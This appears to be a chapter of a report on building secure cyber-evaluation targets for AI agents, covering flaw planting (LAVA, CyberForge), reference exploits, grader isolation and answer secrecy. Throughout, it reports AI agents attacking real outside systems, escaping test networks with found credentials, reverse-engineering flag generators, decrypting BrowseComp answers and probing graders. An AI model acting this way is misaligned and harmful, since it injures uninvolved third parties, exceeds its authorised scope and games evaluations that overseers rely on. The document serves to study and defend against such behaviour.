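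The written scope was also incomplete. It listed permitted and forbidden systems but, as OpenAI reports, did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet. A stranger's GitHub project was on neither list. AISI had previously seen no clear need for such instructions with alignment-trained models. It has since tightened its controls, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

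### Names, addresses and scope

Most of these incidents suggest simple rules for designing a target. Suppose evaluators give the web shop an invented name and a .com address they have not registered. An agent that cannot get past the login page may search for the shop's name, and could then attack whoever owns that address.

Evaluators can avoid this by using only domain names that they own or that nobody can register. The internet standard RFC 2606 reserves several endings for names of the second kind, including .test and .example. RFC 5737 reserves three blocks of numeric addresses for documentation, such as 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, and these suit the addresses mentioned in a scenario's manuals and emails. The scenario's machines can use the private address ranges common on office networks.

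A reserved domain name, such as one ending in .test, makes it obvious that a shop is not real. Mythos 5 treated even security certificates and the date as clues that it was in a simulation, so a .test address would very likely be another. Anthropic also found that models seem more likely to do harm once they have concluded that their surroundings are fake. A domain that the evaluators own looks ordinary and is probably the better choice for the main target, as long as they keep renewing it. If the registration lapses, a stranger can buy the name while old copies of the test still point to it.

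Owning the target's domain name does not prevent a model from reaching a similarly named site by mistake. Irregular reports one case in which a model strayed to a site whose name was only somewhat similar to the target's. It now recommends rechecking names before each run, since people keep registering new domains.

Every outside service the scenario mentions also needs a local copy. If the setup instructions refer to PyPI, the test should contain a private registry that the fictional company's machines install packages from. Publishing a malicious package there would then be a legitimate solution that harms nobody. The copy has to be complete enough for the attack to work from start to finish. If a private registry had required a phone number, Mythos 5 would have gone back outside the test to look for one. Each run should also have its own copy, given what OpenAI's agents did with a shared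 package service.

Before each run, the evaluators should confirm that the agent can reach the target but nothing outside the test. Checking only from the agent's own machine is not enough. The research model reached the internet through the machines it was attacking, which had their own connection, and Mythos 5 reached it with credentials it found during the task. The evaluators could run their reference exploit and test for outside access from each machine it compromises, using each credential it finds.

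The target also has to keep working for the whole run. A check at the start would not have helped the research model, whose target worked for a day and then vanished, or the early Opus 4.6, which broke its own target. Software could monitor the target and end the run as soon as the target stops responding.

Finally, the agent needs a written scope. For the web shop, the scope might limit attacks to the shop at a given address, rule out any site with the same name elsewhere, and require the agent to stop if it reaches the public internet. It should also state the purpose of any permitted internet access and give the agent a command for ending the run.

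What the models are told about the scope must also be accurate. By telling the models that they had no internet access, Anthropic gave them a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise. The people running the test also need to agree on the scope. In Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, a source says that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations. Their public accounts still differ in emphasis. Anthropic and OpenAI call the open connection a misconfiguration, while Irregular adds that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test.

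A written scope cannot contain an agent by itself. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers inserted a reminder of the scope into replays of Mythos 5's run, near points where it had taken harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These replays started with a model already committed to its plan, so a scope stated at the outset may work better than the reminders did. But the run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and a scope stated only at the start may lose its effect over that many.

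### Would better-behaved models make this unnecessary?

These precautions may be less necessary if newer models respect their limits. The best evidence that they do comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy security infrastructure that a model might try to compromise instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it was not just refusing to work.

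Anthropic's newer models have improved too, though less completely. The company simulated a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, while an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But when Anthropic replayed the research model's run from just before it attacked its neighbours, Opus 5 held back less often than the research model did.

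A simulated test can show that two models behave differently under the same conditions, and a gap between 56% and zero is unlikely to be chance unless there were very few tests. But it cannot show how either model would behave on a real system. A model might leave a decoy alone because it is out of scope or because the model recognises it as a decoy. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

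Bad behaviour in a simulation is also ambiguous, because a model that says nobody can get hurt is right. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in simulated versions of the AISI incident, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators who follow this advice should take a failed decoy test seriously and be more cautious about drawing conclusions from a pass.

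Rare failures are also hard to catch. If a model attacks an outsider in one run out of 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Decoy tests improve the odds by using tasks on which models are most likely to cheat, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to include. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated and real and had no solution within its scope.

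Even a perfect record for one model would be weak evidence of how the next will behave, and evaluators test new models because they do not yet know what those models will do. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training, so the released version's good behaviour does not show that these versions will behave well. After investigating Mythos 5's alignment, AISI (2026) still held its earlier view that containment should not depend on the model's good behaviour. Registering a domain, running a private package registry and checking the network before a run take little effort compared with the harm of a break-in at a company that never agreed to take part.

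## How a flaw is planted and the target checked

Several of the agents that attacked outsiders were working on a target that had stopped responding or that they could not break into. Evaluators can prevent some of these cases by confirming, before any agent starts, that the planted flaw works and that the task can be solved. Researchers developed the basic methods years ago to test conventional bug-finding tools.

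### From LAVA to the AI Cyber Challenge

People used to judge a bug-finding tool mainly by running it on real software and counting the bugs it found, which didn't show how many it had missed. In 2016, *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues) described a system that plants bugs automatically, so the tester knows how many there are to find. Collecting known bugs by hand was slow, and one set of 14 took about six months. Published collections also became less useful as tests, because toolmakers could tune their tools to them. The researchers wanted bugs to be so easy to produce that a collection would be "essentially disposable". Each bug also had to come with an input that triggers it and stay dormant on almost all other inputs.

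LAVA runs a program on an ordinary file and tracks where each byte of the file goes. It looks for bytes that the program copies nearly unchanged and that have little effect on which path the program takes, because changing them will not send it down a different one. At a later point in the run, LAVA inserts code that corrupts a memory operation if those bytes equal a chosen value. In one example, a file triggers the bug if its first four bytes spell "lava". LAVA then compiles the altered program and runs it on the altered file to confirm that the bug works. The researchers tested about 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and between 9.5% and 53.4% worked, depending on the program.

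According to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*, many popular tools detected only 2% of the planted bugs. A follow-up, *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016), describes a plan to give developers new collections of unknown bugs on demand and grade their results automatically.

The LAVA researchers also considered removing a program's existing safety checks. This would have been more realistic, since programmers do forget checks, but they had no efficient way to find an input that would trigger the resulting bug. Crude edits could also break the program. When the researchers replaced a safer text-copying function in the command shell bash with a less safe one, bash crashed immediately.

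DARPA, the US defence research agency, planted flaws for its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. In the final, automated systems built by seven teams spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in real open-source software and writing patches. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that DARPA had not planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) put that number at 25, across ten projects, in *SoK*, a study based on the organisers' records.

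The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand as variations on old, publicly known vulnerabilities, so that the flaws could not have been in the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues add that a few of the 63 were zero-days that came to light while the organisers were preparing the challenges, rather than planted flaws. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later reduced the total to 63, which raised the detection rate from 77% to 86%.

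Planted flaws are useful for measuring what a system missed, in this case 9 of 63. They are less useful for counting false alarms, because a system may correctly report a flaw that nobody planted, as the real vulnerabilities show. The organisers addressed false alarms separately by giving the systems 13 ready-made bug reports, 5 of them false, and asking them to identify the valid ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the challenges with *fuzzing*, a technique that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to find ones that crash it. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model. The organisers made some of these easy deliberately, to test patching. But evaluators who want to measure a model's reasoning should run a fuzzer on the target first, because otherwise they may instead measure whether the agent knows how to start one.

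### How CyberForge plants a flaw

CyberForge, which Lbath and colleagues released in August 2026, weakens checks that are already in the code, an approach the LAVA researchers had rejected. It uses a language model to make these changes and to work out which inputs will trigger the resulting flaw.

The first step is to choose a project. Candidates are C or C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. OSS-Fuzz supplies build instructions and harnesses, which are small programs that feed inputs to parts of each project. A project qualifies only if all its tests pass on the unmodified code, with identical results in five runs. If tests failed at random, it would be unclear whether a planted edit had broken something. A hundred projects qualified, and 80 of them yielded at least one flaw.

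CyberForge then ranks places in the code within functions that a harness can reach. It favours functions that handle outside data, such as file parsers, and estimates how easily an input could set off a fault at each place. A good site has its safety check close to the operation the check protects, with no other check nearby that would stop a malformed input. CyberForge limits the number of sites per file to avoid near-duplicates.

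The model then receives the function, the exact site, the type of weakness wanted and the input format. It makes one small edit that weakens the existing check, for example by deleting it or by letting it accept a value one too large. The edit must stay within one file, add no new branches and leave the protected operation unchanged. CyberForge compiles the result and runs the project's tests, and if either step fails, the model tries again.

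The model must also write a script that triggers the fault in a single run. As a fallback, a fuzzer tries for 90 seconds to trigger the fault in the altered program, starting from sample files in the right format. To detect the fault, CyberForge compiles the program with sanitizers, which report an error when it misuses memory.

CyberForge then accepts the edit and its input only if the normal tests pass and the input triggers the flaw in the altered program but not in the original. The web shop had to meet the same two conditions.

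A second version of the process plants flaws that the harnesses cannot reach. It finds sites by comparing the project's functions with functions that once contained real vulnerabilities, or by letting specialist agents explore the code. Other agents trace whether outside input can reach the planted flaw and build an input to trigger it. Before accepting a flaw and its input, this version also checks that the sanitizer reports the expected type of error in the expected place. It produced 391 of the 1,034 accepted flaws, and the harness-based version produced the other 643.

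Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts, about 6.4%, produced an accepted flaw. The most common failure was an input that never triggered anything. In one comparison, a model working in a single pass produced an edit that compiled and passed the tests 68.2% of the time, but none of these edits passed the final check. With the full process, 7.5% did. A plausible edit is therefore very weak evidence that a program contains a usable flaw. Even with so many failures, Lbath and colleagues spent only $253 on electricity to generate the whole collection, or about 25 cents per accepted flaw.

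The collection covers 63 types of weakness, but most of the flaws are memory errors. Of all the flaws, 194 are reads past the end of a buffer, and only 2 are incorrect authorization, the kind planted in the web shop. A sanitizer would not flag a customer reading someone else's invoice, because no memory error occurs. To check a flaw like that, evaluators have to confirm that one of the two versions returns the manager's invoice and the other returns an error message.

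### A removed length check

Suppose a program prints address labels from a file. Each label starts with a number giving the length of its text, and the program handles it in four steps:

1. Read the length.
2. If the length is over 1,000 bytes, reject the file.
3. If the length is more than the number of bytes left in the file, reject the file.
4. Copy that many bytes onto the label.

The evaluators delete step 3. They then make a file containing a label with a recorded length of 500 bytes but only 20 bytes of text. The original program rejects this file. The altered program copies the 20 bytes of text and the next 480 bytes of memory, and the sanitizer reports the error. Files made by ordinary software record lengths correctly, so the program's normal tests still pass and the evaluators accept the pair.

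Other candidates fail for different reasons:

| Edit and input | Normal tests | Altered program | Original program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 deleted; label claims 500 bytes but has 20 | Pass | Flaw triggers | File rejected | Accept |
| Steps 3 and 4 deleted, so every label is blank | Fail | Not run | Not run | Reject: the program no longer works |
| Step 3 deleted, but another routine has already compared the lengths | Pass | File rejected | File rejected | Reject: no input reaches the flaw |
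| Step 3 deleted; the file contains a damaged logo that crashes the program | Pass | Crash | Crash | Reject: the crash has nothing to do with the edit |
| Step 3 rewritten so that an empty label crashes the program; the file has an empty label | Pass | Crash | No crash | Reject: wrong error in the wrong place |

The candidate with the empty label meets both basic conditions, assuming no test includes an empty label. Only the extra check on the type and location of the error catches it. The damaged logo is useless for the evaluation, but it has exposed a real bug, which the evaluators should report to the program's maintainers.

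CyberForge planted a flaw much like this one in Guetzli, Google's program for compressing JPEG images. The file that triggers the flaw is 504 bytes long but contains a segment with a declared length of 65,535 bytes, so the altered program reads about 65,000 bytes past the end. The program still checks the maximum length, as in step 2 of the label printer, and Lbath and colleagues point out that this can make the code look adequately protected to a reviewer.

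Passing the normal tests does not prove that the rest of the program still works as before. Zhang and colleagues had two AI tools write patches for the flaws in DARPA's competition. Of the 110 patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found 46 wrong, some because they changed the program's behaviour in ways no test covered. A planted edit is less likely to cause such a change, since the typical CyberForge edit changes only two lines, but someone should still read each edit before it goes into a test.

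Running an input once may not be enough either. One flaw in the competition crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran a correct input only once and discarded it because the program didn't crash. If an input triggers the flaw in a fraction q of runs, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.2, a single run misses the flaw 80% of the time, while 20 runs all miss it only about 1% of the time. A grader that tests an agent's submission can miss a flaw in the same way.

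### How closely the edits resemble real ones

To see whether its planted flaws look like real ones, Lbath and colleagues compared the edits with 300 patches for real vulnerabilities. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

For example, F(x) could be the share of planted edits that touch at most x functions, and G(x) the same share for real patches. If 90% of the planted edits touched only one function, compared with 73.5% of the real patches, and the gap was smaller at every other x, D would be 0.165. A distance of 0 would mean the two distributions were identical.

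For functions, the distance between the planted edits and real patches was 0.165. No fixed value counts as "similar", so the researchers also measured the distance between two sets of real patches, which was 0.190. By this measure, the planted edits were no further from real patches than one set of real patches was from another.

The other results are less favourable. For the number of files touched, the distance was 0.123, nearly twice the 0.065 between the two real sets. For the number of separate blocks of changed lines, it was 0.243, against 0.205 between the real sets. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the edits broadly resemble real patches, which is reasonable for the functions but overstates the similarity for files. The mismatch in files probably comes from the rule that confines most edits to one file, since 1,025 of the 1,034 flaws changed only one.

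These figures measure the shape of an edit, not whether an agent reading the code would find the flaw as hard to notice as a real one. The comparison is also between planted flaws and the repairs of real ones, and a maintainer who adds a missing check may well also tidy the surrounding code.

### From training data to test targets

CyberForge was built to train agents to patch vulnerabilities. The fine-tuned models improved, with the largest going from solving 58.0% of tasks on a separate patching benchmark to 72.7%. Evaluators could reuse most of the method, including the stable tests, the small edits and the comparison with a clean copy. But Lbath and colleagues have made the code and data public, so evaluators who want a secret test would have to run the process privately instead of using the existing collection.

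The checks would also need to be stricter for a test than for training. A faulty task in training only wastes some computing time, because the researchers discard every unsuccessful run, but in a test it counts as a failure and lowers the agent's score.

Another problem is that CyberForge tends to discard flaws that are difficult to trigger, because it keeps only those that its own model or fuzzer managed to trigger. The model, Gemma 4 31B, is far weaker than the systems that evaluators most need to test, although it is given the flaw's location, so an agent that has to search for the flaw faces a harder task. A fuzzer found the triggering input for 421 of the 1,034 flaws, and these may provide little evidence of a frontier model's ability to reason about code.

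CyberForge produces proofs of vulnerability but not exploits. A proof of vulnerability is enough for teaching a model to patch, since the patched program only has to withstand the triggering input, but it is not enough for testing whether an agent can break in.

### Why a target needs a reference exploit

Imagine the label printer runs on a server and the flag is in a separate file on the same machine. The planted flaw has passed every check. An agent can use it to print 480 bytes of the program's memory, but the program never loads the flag into memory. If the flaw offers no way to read other files, the agent cannot succeed however skilled it is, and the evaluators will record its failure as a lack of skill.

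A reference exploit can show that a seeded target is solvable. To be convincing, it has to start with the same account, network access and security settings as the agent, and it has to submit the flag to the real grader. A successful run confirms that the flag is in place, the service is reachable and the grader accepts a correct answer. It does not show that an agent can find the same solution in the time allowed, because the person who wrote the exploit knew where the flaw was.

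ExploitGym shows how hard it is to meet this standard with real vulnerabilities. Of its 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 concern V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 concern the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues confirmed that each vulnerability could be triggered. Some kernel tasks came with a published exploit, which the researchers reduced to a simple proof of vulnerability. Many other tasks came from fuzzers, whose reports show that a program misbehaves but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. The benchmark therefore does not have a working exploit for every task, and the researchers acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible.

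OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model in its internal evaluations, despite many attempts. If all of these are impossible, a perfect agent would score 78%.

Some of the unsolved tasks are probably just very hard. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models together solved 239 tasks and left 659 unsolved. OpenAI's figure implies that the number solved has since risen to 700. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's may include flags captured through other flaws, but they show that it would have been unwise to call the 659 impossible. Time limits also matter. When the researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two, it kept solving new ones well after the two-hour mark.

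The unsolved tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face incident. They made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI names impossible tasks as one of the causes, along with the models' persistence and the messages from other agents. It found that the unsolved tasks contributed significantly to models probing their test environment. AISI's agents were in a similar position when a misconfigured prompt made them think that no permitted solution existed.

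This does not prove that impossibility caused the trouble, because hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. The distinction matters little for an evaluator, because a task with no known solution is a poor measure of skill and a likely place for an agent to start looking for another way to score. Checking that a task can be solved is therefore a safety measure as well as a scientific one.

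Wang and colleagues correctly reply that the lack of published exploits limits contamination, but an exploit that the evaluators wrote and kept private would not cause any. The researchers say that the real obstacle was the extreme difficulty of writing so many exploits. Seeded targets make this easier because evaluators can choose a flaw that they know how to exploit, though they must then keep the exploit secret too. The lack of published solutions also did not stop OpenAI's agents from going to Hugging Face to look for material about the test.

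A reference exploit also has to match the exact configuration that the agent will face, because an exploit that works with defences off doesn't show that the task can be solved with them on. ExploitGym can run each task with or without standard defences, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

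### Captured flags and the intended flaw

Even when a task has a solution, the agent may find a different one, so ExploitGym counts a flag as a success only if the agent captured it by exploiting the given vulnerability. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results with a two-hour limit and the standard defences off.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the given flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
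| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags by another route, and Mythos Preview captured 69 that way. The two models captured almost the same number of flags in total, but Mythos Preview did much better on the task it was given.

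Usually, the agent found a more useful flaw while studying the intended one, such as weaker checks in neighbouring code, and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the intended flaw could not be exploited and looked for another by reading the source code or, in a few cases, running a fuzzer. An agent may also recall other vulnerabilities in an old version of the software.

The researchers had ruled out some easier ways to capture the flag beforehand. They removed functions from the V8 test program that would have let an agent run system commands or read files directly. They also excluded programs designed to let scripts do these things, because an agent could have captured the flag there without exploiting a memory error.

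Wang and colleagues had two AI judges, Codex CLI running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.6, decide which flaw an agent had used. Each judge received the record of the run, the exploit files, a description of the intended vulnerability and the input that triggers it. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 cases (93.9%), and a human decided the rest.

To test the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs and settled their disagreements by discussion. They dropped one run that neither could classify. Codex CLI matched the human label in all 58 remaining cases and Claude Code in 56. In both of its mistakes, Claude Code accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug as a use of the intended one.

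This is good agreement, but the sample is small. Even a perfect result on 58 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 5%. The judging was also weaker for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, because Claude Code was the only judge of their runs. In the sample, Claude Code wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs that had used another bug. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would belong among its other flags, which would still leave it well ahead of GPT-5.5.

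### When the agent finds another way in

Whether an unintended route counts against the target depends partly on what the evaluators wanted to know. If they wanted to know how dangerous one particular vulnerability is, they learn nothing about it from a flag captured through a different one. This is one reason Wang and colleagues use the stricter count; another is that it allows a fairer comparison between models. If the evaluators wanted to know whether the agent can break into the system at all, the other route is a success, and possibly a more impressive one, since nobody told the agent that the flaw was there. The researchers call it an important sign of capability.

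Some unintended routes exist only because of the test. If the web shop's evaluators gave the manager the password "test" to save time, an agent that guesses it has found a fault in the target. The same goes for a predictable flag or a debugging page that someone forgot to remove. Evaluators should repair these faults and repeat the run. A second vulnerability in real software is different, because an attacker could use it against anyone running that version. Evaluators should record it and report it separately from success on the intended flaw.

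Evaluators who seed a target still have the clean version. To look for both kinds before the test, they can put a flag in that version and let an agent attack it. An agent that captures the flag there has found a route that does not need the planted flaw. Suppose an agent gets the flag from 7 of 10 altered web shops and from 2 of 10 shops with the permission check intact. The missing check then made the difference in about half of the runs. This comparison needs no judge, but it cannot show which route the agent took in any one run. It complements the checks on the flaw itself, which VAST also applies to the variants it generates.

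Real software sometimes contains unknown vulnerabilities before evaluators plant a flaw in it. In DARPA's competition, eight of the 48 scored projects contained no planted flaw and were included only so that competitors could look for unknown ones. The organisers had arranged in advance to report any discoveries privately to the maintainers and to withhold the details until a fix was released or 90 days had passed. Evaluators who plant flaws in real software need a similar arrangement, because the agent may find a vulnerability that still affects the software's users.

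## Keeping targets and answers out of reach

Once evaluators have properly checked a seeded target, they hold a complete answer key. To call the target sequestered, they need to know who may hold each part of the test and where that part must never be.

| Part of the test | Who may hold it | Where it must never be |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The grader, and the target in the one place that the flaw opens | The task's code, the prompt, or any file the agent can read without an attack |
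| Reference exploit, with its triggering input and write-up | The people who build and check the target | The agent's machine, a shared server, or a public site while the target is in use |
| Generator that plants flaws or makes flags | The people who build the target | The target or the agent's machine |
| Grader | Evaluators, on a machine that only they control | Anywhere the agent can read or change it |
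| Target image, the stored copy from which the target starts | Evaluators and the machine that hosts the run | A public registry, or the agent's machine if the agent should attack from outside |
| Run transcripts | Evaluators and named reviewers | Training data, or storage that later agents can reach |

The need to protect the flag generator is easy to overlook. Once OpenAI's agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, they no longer needed to find any of them.

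### A secret flag and a secret method

Evaluators can create a new flag each time they start a target. In the web shop, they would write a random string into the manager's order just before each run. A flag from last week's run would then be useless. If the new flag contains 128 random bits, a single guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right.

Replacing a flag does not hide the method for finding it. Anyone who has read that changing the order number reveals other customers' invoices can get the new flag as easily as the old one.

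In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built 40 tasks from critical vulnerabilities in real web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. The secrets in the tasks were originally fixed in the code. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain that the containers now generate them at run time, in case the old ones had entered training data. But the vulnerabilities haven't changed, so the published information about them still applies.

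The new secrets come from a configurable starting number, confusingly also called a seed. If the same number always produces the same secrets, anyone with the number and the public code can recompute them, so evaluators should keep the number as secret as the answers.

Suppose an agent can solve 30 of 100 tasks by itself. Of the other 70, it remembers only the flag for 7 and a published exploit for 14. Replacing the flags lowers its score from 51 to 44, which is still 14 points too high if the test is meant to measure discovery.

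A remembered method is also harder to detect than a remembered flag, which an agent can submit without any attack appearing in the record. An agent that uses an exploit from memory still carries out a real attack. Milner and colleagues could link most flags to an attack in the record, but this does not show whether the agent devised the attack or remembered it.

### Tasks without a stored answer

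Some graders don't need a stored answer because they can run whatever the agent submits. Shi and colleagues designed SWE-Test this way. They ran a fuzzer on real C and C++ programs and noted each time an input was the first to reach a *branch*, one of the alternative paths at a decision point in the code. The agent receives the source code and the location of one such branch, and must write an input that makes the program take it. The grader then runs the program on that input.

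In the label printer, the branch might reject a file when a label's recorded length exceeds the number of bytes left. The grader only has to check which path the program takes, so it would pass a file with a recorded length of 500 bytes and 20 bytes left, and also one with 90 and 3.

The fuzzer's original input is still an answer, because it proves that the branch is reachable, much as a reference exploit proves that a target is solvable. Shi and colleagues withhold this input. Their grader needs the path it took through the program to give partial credit for following some of that path. The grader awards 2 points for taking the branch, 1 for reaching the function that contains it, and a fraction of a point for getting part of the way there.

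In one version of the test, the agent can ask a restricted checker for this score while it works. Across seven combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate was 36.4% with the checker and 19.3% without it. That version includes the checker deliberately, but the result shows how much an agent can learn from a single number. A grader accidentally left open to agents' queries could distort a score even if it never reveals an answer.

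SWE-Test's main protection is that its tasks had no public solutions at the start. Once an agent finds a working input, that input will work in every later run on the same build, so the transcripts need as much protection as the fuzzer's original input. The tasks also measure whether an agent can reach a branch, which is narrower than hacking. Shi and colleagues call this a proxy because an agent can do it without finding a vulnerability or writing an exploit.

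Their third version has no set target at all. The agent starts with the inputs that a fuzzer has collected over 72 hours, and has 12 hours to reach code that those inputs missed. For each of four measures of coverage, the score is

(final − baseline) / (100 − baseline).

An agent that raises line coverage from 60% to 70% therefore scores 0.25 on that measure. The best of the five models tested averaged 0.31 over 11 programs, and together the models found 13 distinct bugs. The evaluation has no answer key to steal, but inputs saved from one run would give the next agent a large head start.

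### Separating the agent from the answers

A more common approach is to store the answers where the agent cannot access them. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 75 cases in which a real project depends on an outside component with a known vulnerability. The agent has to decide whether the vulnerability affects the project and, if not, why. Annotators with security experience wrote the correct labels by hand.

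The agent works in a container with a single snapshot of the project's code. The researchers deleted the Git history and kept the labels and scoring files outside the container. They let the agent search the web, reasoning that it could find background on the vulnerability but not their labels.

They also checked for leaks. The cases came from public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Only three of the 75 discussed whether the vulnerability was exploitable, and none contained the annotators' label. The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the text of 19 pull requests from memory. Only one of the 38 attempts matched the original, because the text repeated a title already in the prompt. Six attempts ended in a refusal or an empty reply, which reveals little about what the model remembers. Still, this check is more reassuring than the usual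 argument that a benchmark is too new to have leaked.

Publication weakens this protection. The researchers say the metadata they release contains the labels, so an agent with web access might now be able to find them. Anyone who reruns the test would have to block those files or write new cases.

The labels are also easy to guess. Since 53 of the 75 projects are unaffected, an agent that always answered "not affected" would be right 70.7% of the time, close to MiniMax-M2.7's accuracy of 71.1%. The researchers reduce this problem by also asking for the reason and by reporting measures on which a constant answer scores badly, while a random flag would avoid it entirely.

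CVE-Bench's answers are exploits, each of which took between 5 and 24 hours to produce, including setting up the application. According to Steel.dev's *CVE-Bench*, an entry in a registry of benchmarks, the reference exploits are private to prevent contamination. An agent with web access could still develop an exploit the way Zhu and colleagues did, starting from a published demonstration of the vulnerability where one existed, and otherwise from its description and any patches.

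Each CVE-Bench grader runs in the same container as the web application so it can monitor the application continuously. An agent that takes over the application may therefore end up in the same container as its grader. The instructions forbid attacks on the grader, but Zhu and colleagues found that agents sometimes wasted turns analysing it anyway. Putting the grader on a separate machine would be safer, provided the target can report to it without giving the agent access.

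A flag can also make a grader harder to fool. In nine CVE-Bench tasks, the grader originally checked the database's log for traces of an attack, which agents could leave without attacking successfully. The new version requires agents to retrieve data from a particular column. After the change, the tested agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

### Marker strings and encrypted answers

Researchers who publish a benchmark can't control who copies it, but they can make accidental contamination less likely. One method is to put a *marker string*, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file and ask developers to remove any document containing it from their training data. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers apply the filter and copies keep the string. Someone who explains a solution in a blog post will probably leave it out.

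Marker strings can also help detect leaks. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) note that researchers already check whether a model can reproduce such a string, which would suggest that it trained on the marked files. They propose also hiding strings in parts of the test that an honest agent has no reason to read. If one appears in the agent's output, the evaluators should not trust the score. But an agent could read a file without repeating the string, so the absence of a string proves little. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend using software outside the agent's environment to monitor which files the agent opens.

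Another method is to publish the answers in encrypted form, as in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. People who come across the file and programs that collect training data get only scrambled text, but the key was in the benchmark's public code.

The Decoder reports that while Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6, the model suspected that its question came from a test, worked through a list of known benchmarks and identified BrowseComp. It then found the encryption method and key, obtained a copy of the encrypted file from Hugging Face and decrypted all the answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that agents began to recognise the test after processing about 30 million tokens, far more than most people would use on a trivia question.

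The effect on the score was small. Anthropic updated the model's system card, the technical report published with it, after an improved check for unintended solutions. The check flagged three more cases in the best single-agent run, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent run, it flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The flagged cases may not all have involved decryption.

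Encrypting the answers but leaving the key in a public file nearby prevents accidental exposure, but it cannot stop an agent that is looking for the answers and can run code. The evaluators could not close the network in this case, because the task was to search the web. Security benchmarks should assume that their agents are capable, so evaluators who rely on encryption to keep agents out have to keep the key to themselves.

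### When the test is easier to attack than the target

Abdelnabi and colleagues criticize security benchmarks more broadly. An agent that can find vulnerabilities in a target can also look for them in the containers, configuration files and scoring programs around it. If these are less secure than the target, attacking them may be easier than solving the task. In their example, an agent tested on a well-vetted cryptographic library in an ordinary Linux system could find it easier to escape the container than to find a subtle flaw in the library. They conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target.

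The Hugging Face incident supports them. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any model, yet the agents left their test environment through a vulnerability in the package service that, according to OpenAI, was previously unknown.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also cite an audit in which agents exploited every task in some well-known benchmarks. Those agents had instructions to look for exploits, so the audit shows how weak the benchmarks were but not how often an agent would cheat unprompted.

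The criticism applies much less to easy targets. Noticing the web shop's missing check takes a few requests, while breaking out of a properly isolated machine takes far more work. The problem grows with difficulty, so it is worst for the hardest tasks, which developers rely on to detect the most dangerous capabilities.

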